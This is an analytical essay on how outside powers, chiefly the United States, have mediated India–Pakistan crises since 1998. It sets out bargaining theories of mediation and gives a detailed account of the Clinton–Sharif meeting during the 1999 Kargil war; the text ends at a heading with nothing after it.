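# Third-party mediation as a limit on escalation between nuclear rivals

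## What does it mean to say that outside mediation limits escalation?

India and Pakistan have gone through six military crises since they tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and none grew into a major war. In nearly all of them, officials from outside South Asia, especially Americans, telephoned or flew in to press the two governments to stop. A third party is a state or body outside the dispute, such as the United States in these crises, that tries to influence how a crisis ends. Mediation, in the broad sense that fits these cases, is anything a third party does to get the rivals to stop, from carrying a message to threatening a penalty.

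Moeed Yusuf made the case for the importance of outside mediation in 2018, writing in *A New Look at Crisis Management in South Asia* that India and Pakistan "have never terminated a serious crisis on their own". Yusuf was then working at the US Institute of Peace and later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, so he knows these crises both as a scholar and as an official of one side.

Yusuf's remark matters outside South Asia because there is so little evidence from elsewhere. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), counted three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: the Soviet–Chinese border clashes of 1969, the India–Pakistan war at Kargil in 1999 and the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025. India and Pakistan also account for the only two cases of one nuclear state using airpower on another's territory, in 2019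 and 2025. The argument that nuclear powers can keep a small war small therefore rests mostly on these two countries. If Yusuf is right, they had help, and other rivals cannot count on the same result without it.

### The rivalry

The partition of British India in 1947 left India and Pakistan with rival claims to Jammu and Kashmir, on their northern edge. Each controls part of it and claims the whole. They went to war in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, when Pakistan lost its eastern wing, now Bangladesh. A military line, the Line of Control, divides Kashmir between them, and an ordinary international border runs further south. In a crisis, both governments treat a raid across the Line as a smaller step than an attack across the border.

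India is much larger than Pakistan, has stronger conventional forces, and has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan has made no such pledge and treats its nuclear weapons as an equaliser, according to Rakesh Sood's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), an account from the Indian side. Sood estimates that each country has 160 to 180 warheads. Both apparently store their warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, which Yusuf, in *The Pulwama Crisis* (2019), called a major buffer against quick escalation to nuclear use.

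The two armies can talk directly through a hotline between their Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), but they have used it inconsistently in crises. They did not use it during the stand-off of 2001–02, as Yusuf and Zeb (2026) recount in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, and in 2008 the two directors spoke only at the end of December, when the danger had largely passed. In May 2025 they used it to settle the ceasefire. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, drew on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials and found two limits on the hotline. The officers can arrange terms only after their political leaders have decided to stop fighting, and each side has at times feared that the other would use the line to deceive it.

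Pakistan welcomes outside mediation, but India does not. In the Simla Agreement of 1972, signed after their 1971 war, the two countries agreed to settle their differences bilaterally. India holds that this clause ended the older United Nations process on Kashmir and, as NDTV notes, cites it whenever anyone proposes the UN or another third party as a mediator. Pakistan is the weaker side, and Kapur (2005) argued in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that outside mediation might win it better terms on Kashmir than it could get alone.

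India accepts more outside involvement in practice than its doctrine allows. Yusuf and Zeb write that during the 2001–02 stand-off, Indian leaders worked through third parties to put pressure on Pakistan, just as Pakistani leaders worked through them to restrain India. Sood reconciles the practice with the doctrine by noting that outsiders have helped manage the fighting but have not mediated a settlement of the Kashmir dispute. The claim that mediation limits escalation is only about managing crises.

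### Six crises

The table draws on Sood, Yusuf and Zeb and Kapur. Except for 1999, length runs from the trigger to when the immediate danger passed, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Crisis | Trigger | Highest level of force | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, Kargil | Pakistani troops cross the Line of Control and occupy heights near Kargil | Ground war in the mountains; Indian air strikes, with orders not to cross the Line | About eight weeks of fighting |
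| 2001–02 stand-off | Attack on India's parliament, 13 December 2001; attack on an army camp at Kaluchak, 14 May 2002 | Close to a million soldiers mobilised; artillery fire across the Line | About ten months |
| 2008, Mumbai | Ten gunmen attack the city from 26 November; 174 people die | No strikes; military alerts and some troop movements | About a month |
| 2016, Uri | Attack on an army camp, 18 September; 19 soldiers die | Indian commando raids across the Line, which Pakistan denies took place | Eleven days |
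| 2019, Pulwama–Balakot | Car bomb kills at least 40 Indian paramilitaries, 14 February | Indian air strike beyond Kashmir; Pakistani air strikes in reply | About two weeks |
| 2025, Pahalgam | Gunmen kill 26 people at a tourist spot, 22 April | Missile and drone strikes deep inside both countries, including on air bases | Eighteen days, four of them fighting |

India has used more force against Pakistan in each crisis since 2016. It sent soldiers on foot to raid near the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a target beyond Kashmir in 2019, and fired cruise missiles at air bases in 2025. Pakistan denied that the 2016 raids had happened, but it responded in kind in 2019 and 2025. The 2025 fighting killed around 70 people, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). The ceiling on escalation, meaning the level of violence that a crisis does not exceed, has therefore risen, but it has stayed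 below an invasion across the international border and the use of nuclear weapons.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant, and the two sides may disagree about where it begins. India presented its first strikes of May 2025 as a measured response to terrorism, one that left Pakistan free to end the fighting there. McClafferty found that Pakistan dated the crisis from those strikes and regarded them as the first escalation.

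The Uri episode of 2016 is the hardest to reconcile with Yusuf's remark. Indian commandos crossed the Line at night, and afterwards the Indian operations director told his Pakistani counterpart that the operation was over. Pakistan denied that any raid had occurred, so its leaders did not have to retaliate. Sood writes that the United States did not get involved, but Yusuf writes that American officials persuaded Pakistan that India would go no further and discouraged it from hitting back. Yet he and Zeb credit Pakistan's denial with keeping the affair from becoming a full crisis.

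One can defend the 2018 remark by saying that Uri was not a "serious" crisis, which is reasonable given that the raids were small. But if an episode doesn't count as serious because the two governments ended it quickly themselves, the remark becomes true by definition and provides no evidence about mediators.

### What a mediator does

Mediators in these crises have done four different kinds of work, and the Mumbai crisis of 2008 had examples of most of them.

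Third parties pass messages between the rivals. On 28 November 2008, during the Mumbai attack, Pakistan's president, Asif Zardari, took a call from a man who said he was India's foreign minister and threatened imminent war. By Yusuf and Zeb's account, the caller was an Al Qaeda operative in a Pakistani jail. Pakistan's military began taking extra precautions against an Indian attack, and hours passed before Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, established that the call was a hoax. Messengers can also add confusion. Later in the crisis, Senator John McCain visited the region and indicated to Pakistani leaders that India meant to strike and that Washington could not prevent it. It was unclear whether anyone had authorised him to say so. Pakistan replied through the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, threatening immediate retaliation.

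Third parties also urge restraint, which is the easiest thing for them to do, but its effect is the hardest to establish. American officials publicly asked India not to act hastily after the Mumbai attacks. India did not strike, but it may have held back even without being asked.

Vouching requires more of a mediator, who must assure one side that the other will keep its word and risk some of its own credibility on that promise. According to Yusuf's 2018 book, *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, the United States did this in 2001–02 when it vouched for Pakistan's promises to act against anti-India militants. A guarantor can lose that credibility. Yusuf observed in 2019 that third parties had repeatedly promised India that they would press Pakistan over terrorism but had never done so effectively, which fed India's impatience with restraint.

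Finally, mediators coerce rivals through leverage, the ability to reward or punish a rival enough to change its choice. In 1999 the United States and other powers threatened Pakistan with isolation and economic consequences, and in 2002 American travel advisories hurt the Indian economy. In 2008 Washington pushed Pakistan to arrest leaders of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the militant group behind the Mumbai attack. At American prompting, China let Pakistan know that it would not hold up UN sanctions on the accused.

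What a mediator needs depends on the kind of mediation. Carrying messages requires access to both capitals and a reputation for accuracy, which a small state can have. To coerce the rivals, a mediator needs power over both, and few states have ever had that over two nuclear powers at once.

### Ending a crisis, capping it, and changing its course

"Mediation limits escalation" can mean at least three things, and arguments about South Asia often shift between them. It can mean that mediators end crises, in that the shooting or mobilisation stops when it does because of something a third party did. It can mean that they cap crises, holding the violence below some level while the confrontation continues. Or it can be a counterfactual claim that the violence would have gone further without the mediator.

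Taken literally, Yusuf's 2018 remark is only about how crises end. Records of calls, visits and concessions can help prove such a claim. But a mediator can end a crisis without having limited its escalation, if the crisis had already peaked and would have ended a week later anyway.

A cap on escalation is harder to show. The best evidence would be a government's plan for something worse, together with its reasons for dropping it. Sometimes only the plan comes to light. Yusuf and Zeb report that India prepared a major commando operation across the Line of Control for January 2002 and called it off. This shows that something held India back, but not what it was.

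The counterfactual claim, that the rivals would have escalated further without mediation, requires the most evidence because more than one thing may have been holding them back. Suppose an American envoy pressed India not to attack, but fear of nuclear war would have stopped India at the same point anyway. Then the envoy's pressure made no difference to how far the crisis escalated.

Mumbai again shows how much these claims can differ. Pakistan's national security adviser recalled that his government had put the chance of Indian military action at 50 to 60 per cent. Rice and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs visited both capitals, Pakistan made arrests, and the crisis faded, so the Americans can reasonably claim to have helped end it. It is less clear why India did not attack. Sood, who spoke to people in Delhi at the time, found two schools of thought. One held that Pakistan's readiness to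 use nuclear weapons first had deterred India. The other held that India lacked the means to hit the militants' leaders without killing bystanders, and so relied on Washington to put pressure on Pakistan. Yusuf and Zeb add that India told the United States it was not planning to attack, and if it meant this, there was little escalation for a mediator to limit.

### Nuclear weapons as the ceiling

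The main rival explanation is that nuclear deterrence limits escalation without outside help. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability–instability paradox. If two states can each answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of their own, neither can gain by starting a nuclear war, and each knows that the other knows this. A conventional war between them is therefore unlikely to turn nuclear, which is the stability. But a state that expects a small fight to stay non-nuclear has less to fear from starting one, so small fights become more likely. McClafferty describes nuclear deterrence as a "ceiling" on escalation, with room for violence underneath. She concludes that May 2025 fitted this pattern, though at a more dangerous level than before and with signs that the two sides' control was weakening.

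The theory predicts both the frequent crises and the absence of major war. But Kapur objected in 2005 that it predicts the opposite of how each side behaved in South Asia. If both sides thought nuclear escalation unlikely, Pakistan's weapons would give it little protection against India's larger army, so Pakistan should have been cautious and India bold. Instead, up to that time, Pakistani troops or their proxies had kept crossing into Indian territory, and India had refused to strike back across the Line of Control.

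Kapur's explanation was that the nuclear danger is substantial. A limited clash will probably not go nuclear at once, but it could grow into a full-scale war that does. India's fear of such a war shields Pakistan while Pakistan makes small gains. The same fear attracts foreign governments, whose mediation Pakistan wants. Kapur still held this view in 2008, in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*.

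Part of Kapur's evidence no longer holds. India has struck across the Line or the border after three major attacks since 2016, which looks more like the boldness that the paradox predicts of the stronger side. But he is still right that nuclear weapons frighten third parties into stepping in, as well as frightening the rivals themselves. Sood gives most of the credit for containing these crises to deterrence and the restraint of the two leaderships, but agrees that Pakistan's nuclear signals are partly meant to bring in outside powers. Yusuf's theory of brokered bargaining treats a crisis as a three-way contest in which both rivals try to use the mediator's fear of nuclear war. Deterrence and mediation therefore tend to appear together, and a crisis in which both were at work cannot by itself show which one limited escalation.

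Whether nuclear weapons or American pressure limited escalation between India and Pakistan could be decisive for the United States and China, since both are nuclear powers and no stronger state could restrain them. If nuclear weapons did, they might place a similar limit on a clash between the two countries over AI compute (the chips, data centres and power supply behind advanced AI). But if American pressure did, the United States and China would need some other way to stop escalating.

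## How can a stronger outside power hold a crisis down?

Nuclear rivals already have strong reasons to avoid a major war, so a theory of mediation has to explain what an outsider adds. Cold War theories offered little help because they dealt with the United States and the Soviet Union. No other state was stronger than either of them, and scholars treated a nuclear crisis as a contest between two players. Yusuf's theory of brokered bargaining adds a stronger outside power as a third player.

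### Brokered bargaining

The theory starts from the third party's fear of nuclear war. In Yusuf's account, this fear led the United States to enter the crises of 1999, 2001–02 and 2008 largely unasked, and to put de-escalation ahead of its other interests in the region. The political scientist Vipin Narang had described a weaker nuclear state that deliberately draws a patron into its crisis. A review of Yusuf's book in South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, points out that his third party has its own reasons to intervene.

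India and Pakistan each fear that the third party will favour the other. Yusuf wrote in 2018 that neither trusted the United States to be impartial, but each believed that Washington could influence the other. Each also knew that openly defying the United States might lead it to side with the other.

Each government in the crisis alternates between escalating and deferring to the third party. It raises the risk of war, by mobilising troops or making nuclear threats, to frighten the third party into extracting concessions from the other government. It then defers, perhaps by postponing an attack or arresting militants, before the third party turns against it. The third party meanwhile tries to make both governments care more about its favour than about winning.

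According to the same review in South Asian Voices, a rival backs down when it values the third party's approval and support more than what it could gain by making war look more likely. But nobody can measure either value in advance. If an analyst treats a government's restraint as proof that it valued American approval, every crisis that ends peacefully will look like a case of brokered bargaining.

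Trying to influence the third party is also risky because the rival sees the same signals. A mobilisation meant to alarm Washington may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. The rivals can also misjudge what the third party can do. Yusuf found that Indian thinking in 2001–02 reflected a belief that the United States would not allow an expanded war and could stop Pakistan from using nuclear weapons. A government that counts on rescue may also take more risks, a problem known as moral hazard. Yusuf does not think a peaceful ending is ever assured, and he calls brokered bargaining a theory of process at its core. It explains how three governments behave in a crisis, but does not establish how much further the violence would have gone without the third party.

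Yusuf later advised Pakistan's government on national security, and a theory that puts outsiders at the centre suits Pakistan. But some of his evidence comes from India. He writes that after the Mumbai attacks, the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, told a senior American official that "what little steps Pakistan is taking is because of you", a remark that another review in South Asian Voices highlights. Yusuf also says Pakistan started the Kargil crisis partly in the false hope of outside support.

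Yusuf named four conditions that made American mediation work. First, the United States was willing to lead because it feared nuclear war. Second, no other outside power competed with it; China and Russia went along with American diplomacy, so India and Pakistan could not play one outside power off against another. Third, the outside powers sought only to de-escalate the immediate crisis, suspending any larger interests that conflicted with that goal. Fourth, the United States had working channels to both governments, and each believed that the United States had leverage over the other.

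Even in 2018 he doubted that these conditions would last. He asked whether Washington would still want to lead, whether its officials remembered how earlier crises had gone, and whether its growing closeness to India had reduced its influence in Pakistan. He argues in his book that fear of nuclear war will tend to bring outside powers together even when they are on poor terms. But he warned that uncertainty alone could do damage, because India and Pakistan had come to expect help after past crises and might plan around help that never came.

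Critics also question the theory's assumption that one dominant state will have the attention and the will to intervene. A review in South Asian Voices notes that an inward-looking American president, or several crises at once, could leave it without either. The review also cites the memoir of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief in 1999, who wrote that Pakistan could not yet have delivered a nuclear weapon during the Kargil fighting. That objection weakens the theory less, because the third party acts on the danger it perceives.

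Yusuf extends the theory to other possible nuclear rivalries, including Israel and Iran, the two Koreas, and India and China. The United States is still the third party in each.

### Pivotal deterrence

Timothy Crawford had described a narrower form of outside pressure in *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003). His "pivot" is a state strong enough to change the outcome of a war between two others, and it uses its choice of side to try to deter each from attacking the other. In a review of the book, Knopf (2006) explains that the pivot can make two threats. If a state wants the pivot's help before it goes to war, the pivot can threaten to stay neutral. If a state would attack because it expects the pivot to stay neutral, the pivot has to threaten to help that state's enemy. A firm promise to one side would free that side to attack, so the pivot keeps both sides uncertain about what it will do.

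Crawford's successful cases include Bismarck's efforts to keep Austria and Russia from war in the 1870s and American efforts to restrain Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in the 1960s. His failed cases include Britain in 1914. He argued that pivotal deterrence tends to fail when one of the rivals can find another useful ally. Yusuf and Kirk take a South Asian example from his book. The United States failed to prevent the India–Pakistan war of 1965 at about the time it was holding back Greece and Turkey, which had no good alternatives to American support. When Yusuf and Kirk applied the theory to the crises after 1998, they found that the other great powers now supported American diplomacy. This is close to Yusuf's condition that third parties must not compete.

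Yusuf's third party has more tools than Crawford's pivot. It can offer rewards, impose economic costs, pass on information and guarantee promises, as well as threaten to change sides. But nuclear weapons weaken one of the pivot's two threats, the threat to stand aside, which is hard to believe when everyone expects the country to rush in to prevent a nuclear war.

Knopf adds two criticisms. A rival that hopes the pivot will blame its opponent has a reason to provoke it into escalating first, so the policy can make a crisis worse. The theory also explains success by the distribution of power and the allies available. Leaders can hardly change these during a crisis, so they can learn little from the theory about what to do then.

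### What leverage changes

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is costly. If two states are rational, can divide what they are fighting over and do not seek risk, there is always some settlement both would prefer to war. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to reach it.

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 to either side, so any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize leaves both better off than war. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

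Suppose B offers A only 0.3. A rejects it, because fighting is worth 0.4 to A. B may still have had good reason to make the offer, since it does not know what war would cost A. Say B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A's cost is 0.2. Fighting would then be worth only 0.3 to A, just low enough for A to accept. A safe offer of 0.4 would leave B with 0.6. The low offer leaves B with 0.7 if A accepts and 0.4 if A fights, an average of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. B therefore does better on average by running a 20 per cent risk of war. In *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) work through a similar example in which the best offer carries a 50 per cent risk of war.

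A third party can prevent this war by threatening A with a penalty of 0.15 if it fights on. Fighting is then worth 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, so A accepts the offer of 0.3. If A gives way, the third party never has to impose the penalty, but A must believe that it would. A prefers the offer only if the expected penalty exceeds 0.1, so A must put the chance of suffering it above two-thirds. A reward of 0.15 for stopping would also work, by raising the value of the offer to 0.45.

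If the third party instead supported B, and this cut A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.35, fighting would again be worth 0.25 to A. But B's chance of winning would rise to 0.65 and fighting would be worth 0.55 to B, so B would hold out for more.

| Third party's action | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B | A's share in deals that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
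| Penalty of 0.15 on A | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| Penalty of 0.15 on each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Support that helps B win | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.45 |

Penalties widen the range of possible deals, while taking sides only shifts it. In 2008, American officials seem to have understood the danger of taking sides. Americans had died in the Mumbai attack, and Washington suspected that rogue members of Pakistan's intelligence service might have had a part in it. Yusuf writes that Washington still stopped short of fully backing India, for fear of encouraging it to strike.

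The penalty has to be large relative to the stakes. Fearon measures the losses from war against the value of what the two sides are fighting over, and a sanction should be measured the same way. A sanction that would settle a dispute over a few mountain posts might have no effect on a government that thinks its survival is at risk.

The same arithmetic applies to promises. Suppose B promises to give A something worth 0.5 in the future. If A thinks B is as likely to break the promise as to keep it, the promise is worth 0.25 and A fights. If a guarantor raises A's confidence to 90 per cent, the promise is worth 0.45 and A accepts. The guarantor's job is harder if B expects to grow stronger, because B will then be tempted to break the promise. This is known as a commitment problem.

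Leaders also face a political penalty at home for retreating. If accepting an offer of 0.45 carries a penalty of 0.1 for A's leader, the offer is worth only 0.35 to him and he prefers to fight. Fearon's work suggests that leaders get into this position by making threats in public. The domestic penalty for backing down makes the threats believable, but leaders still face it if they later want to retreat. Presenting the retreat as a favour to Washington may reduce the penalty. If it fell to 0.03, the offer would be worth 0.42 and A's leader would take it. Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, drew on eight case studies and named this protection of a leader's image among the reasons governments accept mediators.

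### Why information is harder to supply

In the worked example, B makes a low offer because it overestimates what war would cost A. If someone could convince B that the cost is only 0.1, B would offer 0.4 and A would accept without being threatened. A would also get more than the 0.3 it settles for under the penalty.

A state cannot prove that it is willing to fight just by saying so, because it would say the same thing if it were bluffing. Fearon illustrates the problem with July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice. To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising its army. Such signals work because they create a real danger of war, which helps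 explain why rivals in a brokered crisis keep raising the risk even when both would like to settle.

One might expect a neutral outsider to have more success. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, showed why it may not. Suppose that a mediator looks into the matter and becomes 90 per cent sure that war would cost A 0.2, so that A would settle for 0.3. If she tells B this, B offers 0.3, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she is wrong and A fights. If she says instead that A will fight for anything less than 0.4, B offers 0.4 and A accepts whatever its costs. A mediator who wants only peace therefore has reason to say that A is resolved, whether she thinks so or not. B can work this out too. It ignores her, falls back on its own estimate and offers 0.3. (In Kydd's own model A's cost can take any value within a range, but the logic is the same.)

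B would have more reason to believe a mediator who wants B to do well. She would tell B when a smaller offer would be enough, so B can learn something from her advice to offer more. But if she is so biased that she would want B to concede nothing even when B, knowing what she knows, would choose to concede, she has a reason to lie and say that no concession is needed.

Kydd compares two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and Galtieri answered that the British would not fight. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was close to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges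 a dissenting view that Russia was no longer on Milosevic's side and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

In South Asia, the argument implies that an American warning about Pakistan's resolve should carry more weight in Delhi as the United States and India grow closer. A warning to Pakistan about India's resolve would be more credible from one of Pakistan's friends. But Kydd deliberately leaves rewards and punishments, which are also part of a mediator's work, out of his model. Pakistan could doubt what Washington says about India and still believe that Washington could cut off aid to Pakistan. This may be why both governments kept dealing with a mediator that neither thought impartial. The Soviet Union had likewise leaned towards India before it brought the two countries to an agreement at Tashkent after their 1965 war. Zartman and Touval concluded that governments accept a mediator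 for the outcome it can deliver, whatever its sympathies.

The mediator also needs her own source of information. Fey and Ramsay proved that if she knows only what the two sides tell her, she can achieve nothing that they could not achieve by talking to each other directly, whatever her own preferences. Both sides have the same reasons to exaggerate their resolve to her as to each other. Fey and Ramsay's example of a mediator with independent information is the US envoy Robert Gates. In 1990, during an earlier India–Pakistan crisis, he used intelligence and the results of war games to argue to each government that war would not be to its advantage.

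This result favours a mediator with satellites over a friendly small state. But the proof compares using a go-between with talking directly, and in several crises India and Pakistan hardly talked. When rivals are barely talking, a messenger can be useful even if she adds nothing of her own.

### When a neutral mediator can help

Other scholars disagree with Kydd about bias, although part of the disagreement is over what neutrality means. Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones, both in a formal model and in data on past disputes. But his impartial mediator prefers a settlement somewhere between the two under discussion, which gives it a reason to be honest. Kydd's unbiased mediator lacks that reason because it does not care about the terms.

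Kydd (2006) came closer to this view in studying mediators who try to build trust between two sides. He found that in a single encounter they succeed only if they care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and are not too averse to conflict. In repeated dealings, mediators who want to keep a reputation for honesty can succeed despite some bias or indifference. The United States has mediated in South Asia often enough to have such a reputation at stake. But it is also extremely averse to nuclear war, which by his reasoning gives India and Pakistan a reason to doubt its word.

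Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, showed how a mediator with no bias, power or information of her own could prevent wars by keeping secrets. In their model, the two sides are unsure of each other's strength. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize, and that a strong state would win four-fifths of what is left from a weak opponent but only half from another strong one. Fighting is then worth 0.64 of the prize to it against a weak opponent and 0.4 against a strong one. It would reject an equal split if it knew its opponent was weak, but accept one if it thought the chance of facing a strong opponent was at least 58 per cent.

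The mediator meets each side privately and sometimes proposes an equal split even when one side has admitted to being weak. The strong state accepts because it cannot tell whether its opponent has admitted weakness. The weak state is willing to be honest because its opponent will not always find out. Fey and Ramsay reached a more pessimistic result because in their model the two sides are unsure about each other's costs of war, not about who would win.

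To stop weak states from pretending to be strong, however, the mediator must be ready to walk away some of the time when both claim strength, and let them fight. Hörner and colleagues concede that a mediator who cannot commit to this may do no better than direct talks. An outsider trying to prevent a nuclear war could hardly make that commitment. The fear that gives the United States its reason to intervene therefore makes it less believable as a source of information and unable to threaten to leave, so it depends more on rewards and penalties.

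Powerful mediators may follow a different pattern. Favretto (2009), in *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, argued that major powers tend to succeed when they are either strongly biased or unbiased, and to fail when they are mildly biased. Strong bias convinces both sides that the power will enforce a settlement with its army, while mild bias leaves them in doubt. Her evidence comes from American and British interventions in the Balkans, and it applies poorly to South Asia, where an outside army could not impose terms on two nuclear states. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, who studied disputes from 1816 to 2001, found support for Kydd's view that bias can make a mediator credible, but also found that some mediators, including democracies, can be credible without it.

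### Five functions to look for

Calls for restraint by themselves change neither what a government knows nor what it stands to lose. A third party that made a difference should have done at least one of five more specific things:

- Intelligence: it told a rival something that the rival could not find out for itself, such as where the other side's forces were. The best evidence is a decision that changed after a briefing.
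- Carrying messages: it was the main channel between the two governments. If the same message also went over the DGMO hotline, the outsider probably mattered less.
- Vouching: its word led one side to accept a promise that it had previously dismissed.
- Penalties: it threatened a rival with a specific loss, or withheld something that the rival needed, and the rival gave way. Timing matters here, because a threat that arrived after a government had decided to stop cannot explain the decision.
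- Face-saving cover: it gave a leader a way to present a retreat as something else, perhaps as a response to an American request. Public statements are poor evidence of this, since a leader who needs cover has every reason to exaggerate the outsider's role, and one who wants to look independent has every reason to deny it.

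## What did the United States do to end the crises of 1999 and 2001–02?

By custom, the Indian and Pakistani armies left their highest posts near Kargil each autumn and returned in spring. A former Indian diplomat recounts in Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton* that over the winter before the 1999 war, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control and occupied posts the Indians had vacated. From there they threatened the road that supplies Ladakh, in India's mountainous north. Pakistan claimed that the men were Kashmiri militants. Strobe Talbott, then the US deputy secretary of state, writes in *Back from nuclear brink* (2004) that Washington concluded that most of the 700 or so intruders belonged to the Pakistani army. The intrusion shocked Delhi all the more because India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had travelled to Lahore that February to open peace talks with his Pakistani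 counterpart, Nawaz Sharif.

### Kargil: pressure on Pakistan

India attacked the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft but kept its forces on its own side of the Line, and American officials wanted them to stay there. The historian Srinath Raghavan writes in *Nawaz Sharif's pleas and Bill Clinton's intervention in the Kargil War* that the Clinton administration worried most that India would cross the Line. It feared that a crossing could draw in China and the Arab states on one side and Russia and Israel on the other, or lead to nuclear war. An Indian diplomat who was deputy head of the embassy in Washington recalls in *Open Magazine* that he heard the same warning in every office he visited. Some Americans thought even bombing on the Indian side was excessive.

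These warnings may have had little to do with India's restraint, which also won it foreign sympathy that it could not have counted on a year after its nuclear tests. But in June, Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, met his American counterpart, Sandy Berger, in Europe and told him that India would escalate if Pakistan did not withdraw. Bruce Riedel, who was President Clinton's adviser on South Asia, reports this in *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world*. His account of the crisis is the most detailed.

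Clinton wrote to both prime ministers in the first week of June. By Talbott's account, he made a Pakistani withdrawal the condition for any settlement and for the American involvement that Pakistan had long wanted. When private messages had no effect, the administration said publicly that the intruders were Pakistani soldiers. Clinton then sent General Anthony Zinni, the head of US Central Command, to tell Sharif and his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, that India would cross the Line of Control if they did not pull back. Raghavan writes that the Pakistanis claimed to be unfazed. In late June, Washington made it known that it would hold up a $100 million International Monetary Fund loan that Pakistan badly needed.

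Sharif did not withdraw, but on 2 July he telephoned Clinton and pleaded with him to intervene personally. The next day he called again to say he was on his way to Washington. Clinton told him not to come unless he was ready to announce an unconditional withdrawal. Sharif came anyway, bringing his wife and children, which the Americans took as a sign that he might not be able to go home.

### The meeting of 4 July

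Clinton and Sharif met at Blair House, the presidential guest house. Clinton's staff had prepared two press statements. One praised Sharif as a peacemaker for restoring the Line of Control, and the other blamed him for the crisis and for the escalation that would follow. Riedel stayed in the room to take notes, though Sharif repeatedly asked him to leave. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn later printed long extracts from Riedel's account.

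Sharif offered to withdraw if India would commit to settling Kashmir by a fixed date. Clinton refused. He said the hostile statement was ready to go out that evening, and that it would also mention Pakistan's support for terrorists in Afghanistan and India. He complained that Sharif had repeatedly promised to help bring Osama bin Laden to justice but had done nothing. By both American accounts, Clinton was angry and Sharif was exhausted and afraid for his life.

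According to Riedel's paper, as quoted in the Times of India (Rajghatta 2002), Sharif could withdraw and regain American sympathy, or stay and fight a wider war with India without it. This resembles the threat to stand aside in Crawford's pivotal deterrence, but it was easier to believe. Clinton only had to release a statement that his staff had already written, rather than convince Sharif that the United States would stay out of a nuclear war, and Sharif had no reason to doubt that he would release it. The loan mattered less, since Washington had been withholding it for days without result.

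Clinton also had help from Pakistan's friends. Riedel briefed the Saudi ambassador, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, who met Sharif at the airport and promised to press the American case on the drive into the city. Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, also contacted Sharif, and even China blamed Pakistan, according to Feinstein's 2002 *Avoiding Another Close Call in South Asia*. By Kydd's reasoning, Sharif had more cause to trust a friend such as Saudi Arabia than an American general.

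After a break, Clinton produced a friendlier statement. Sharif accepted it but asked for one more sentence, promising that the president would take a personal interest in reviving the Lahore talks once both sides respected the Line of Control. Clinton agreed, on the understanding that Pakistan would withdraw first and that the promise was not a reward for withdrawing.

The published text, Clinton's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999), was milder than the conversation. It announces "concrete steps" to restore the Line of Control without saying who will take them, and it does not mention Pakistani troops or a withdrawal. It refers to the Simla Agreement and calls the Lahore dialogue the best forum for settling Kashmir. Talbott quotes a blunter version of the sentence about the steps, possibly from an earlier draft, in which the prime minister himself agrees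 to "concrete and immediate steps". With either version, Sharif could tell Pakistanis that he had brought the American president into the Kashmir dispute.

India gave up very little for this. Writing in India two weeks later, Varadarajan (1999) dismissed the charge that Vajpayee had let the United States become a mediator, on the grounds that Clinton had promised only to encourage talks between India and Pakistan and would probably direct his interest at Pakistan, which had disrupted them. Vajpayee had declined an invitation to join the meeting. Clinton telephoned him during the day to say that he was holding firm, and at one point Vajpayee asked what Clinton wanted him to say.

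The Americans had meant to give Sharif, in Talbott's words, "just enough cover" to go home and order the army to withdraw. That was enough to secure the withdrawal, but it did not save Sharif. In September he sent his brother to Washington for the promised talks on Kashmir, but his brother wanted to discuss only how the United States could keep Sharif in power. Musharraf overthrew Sharif on 12 October, after Sharif tried to remove him.

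### Did Pakistan prepare its nuclear weapons?

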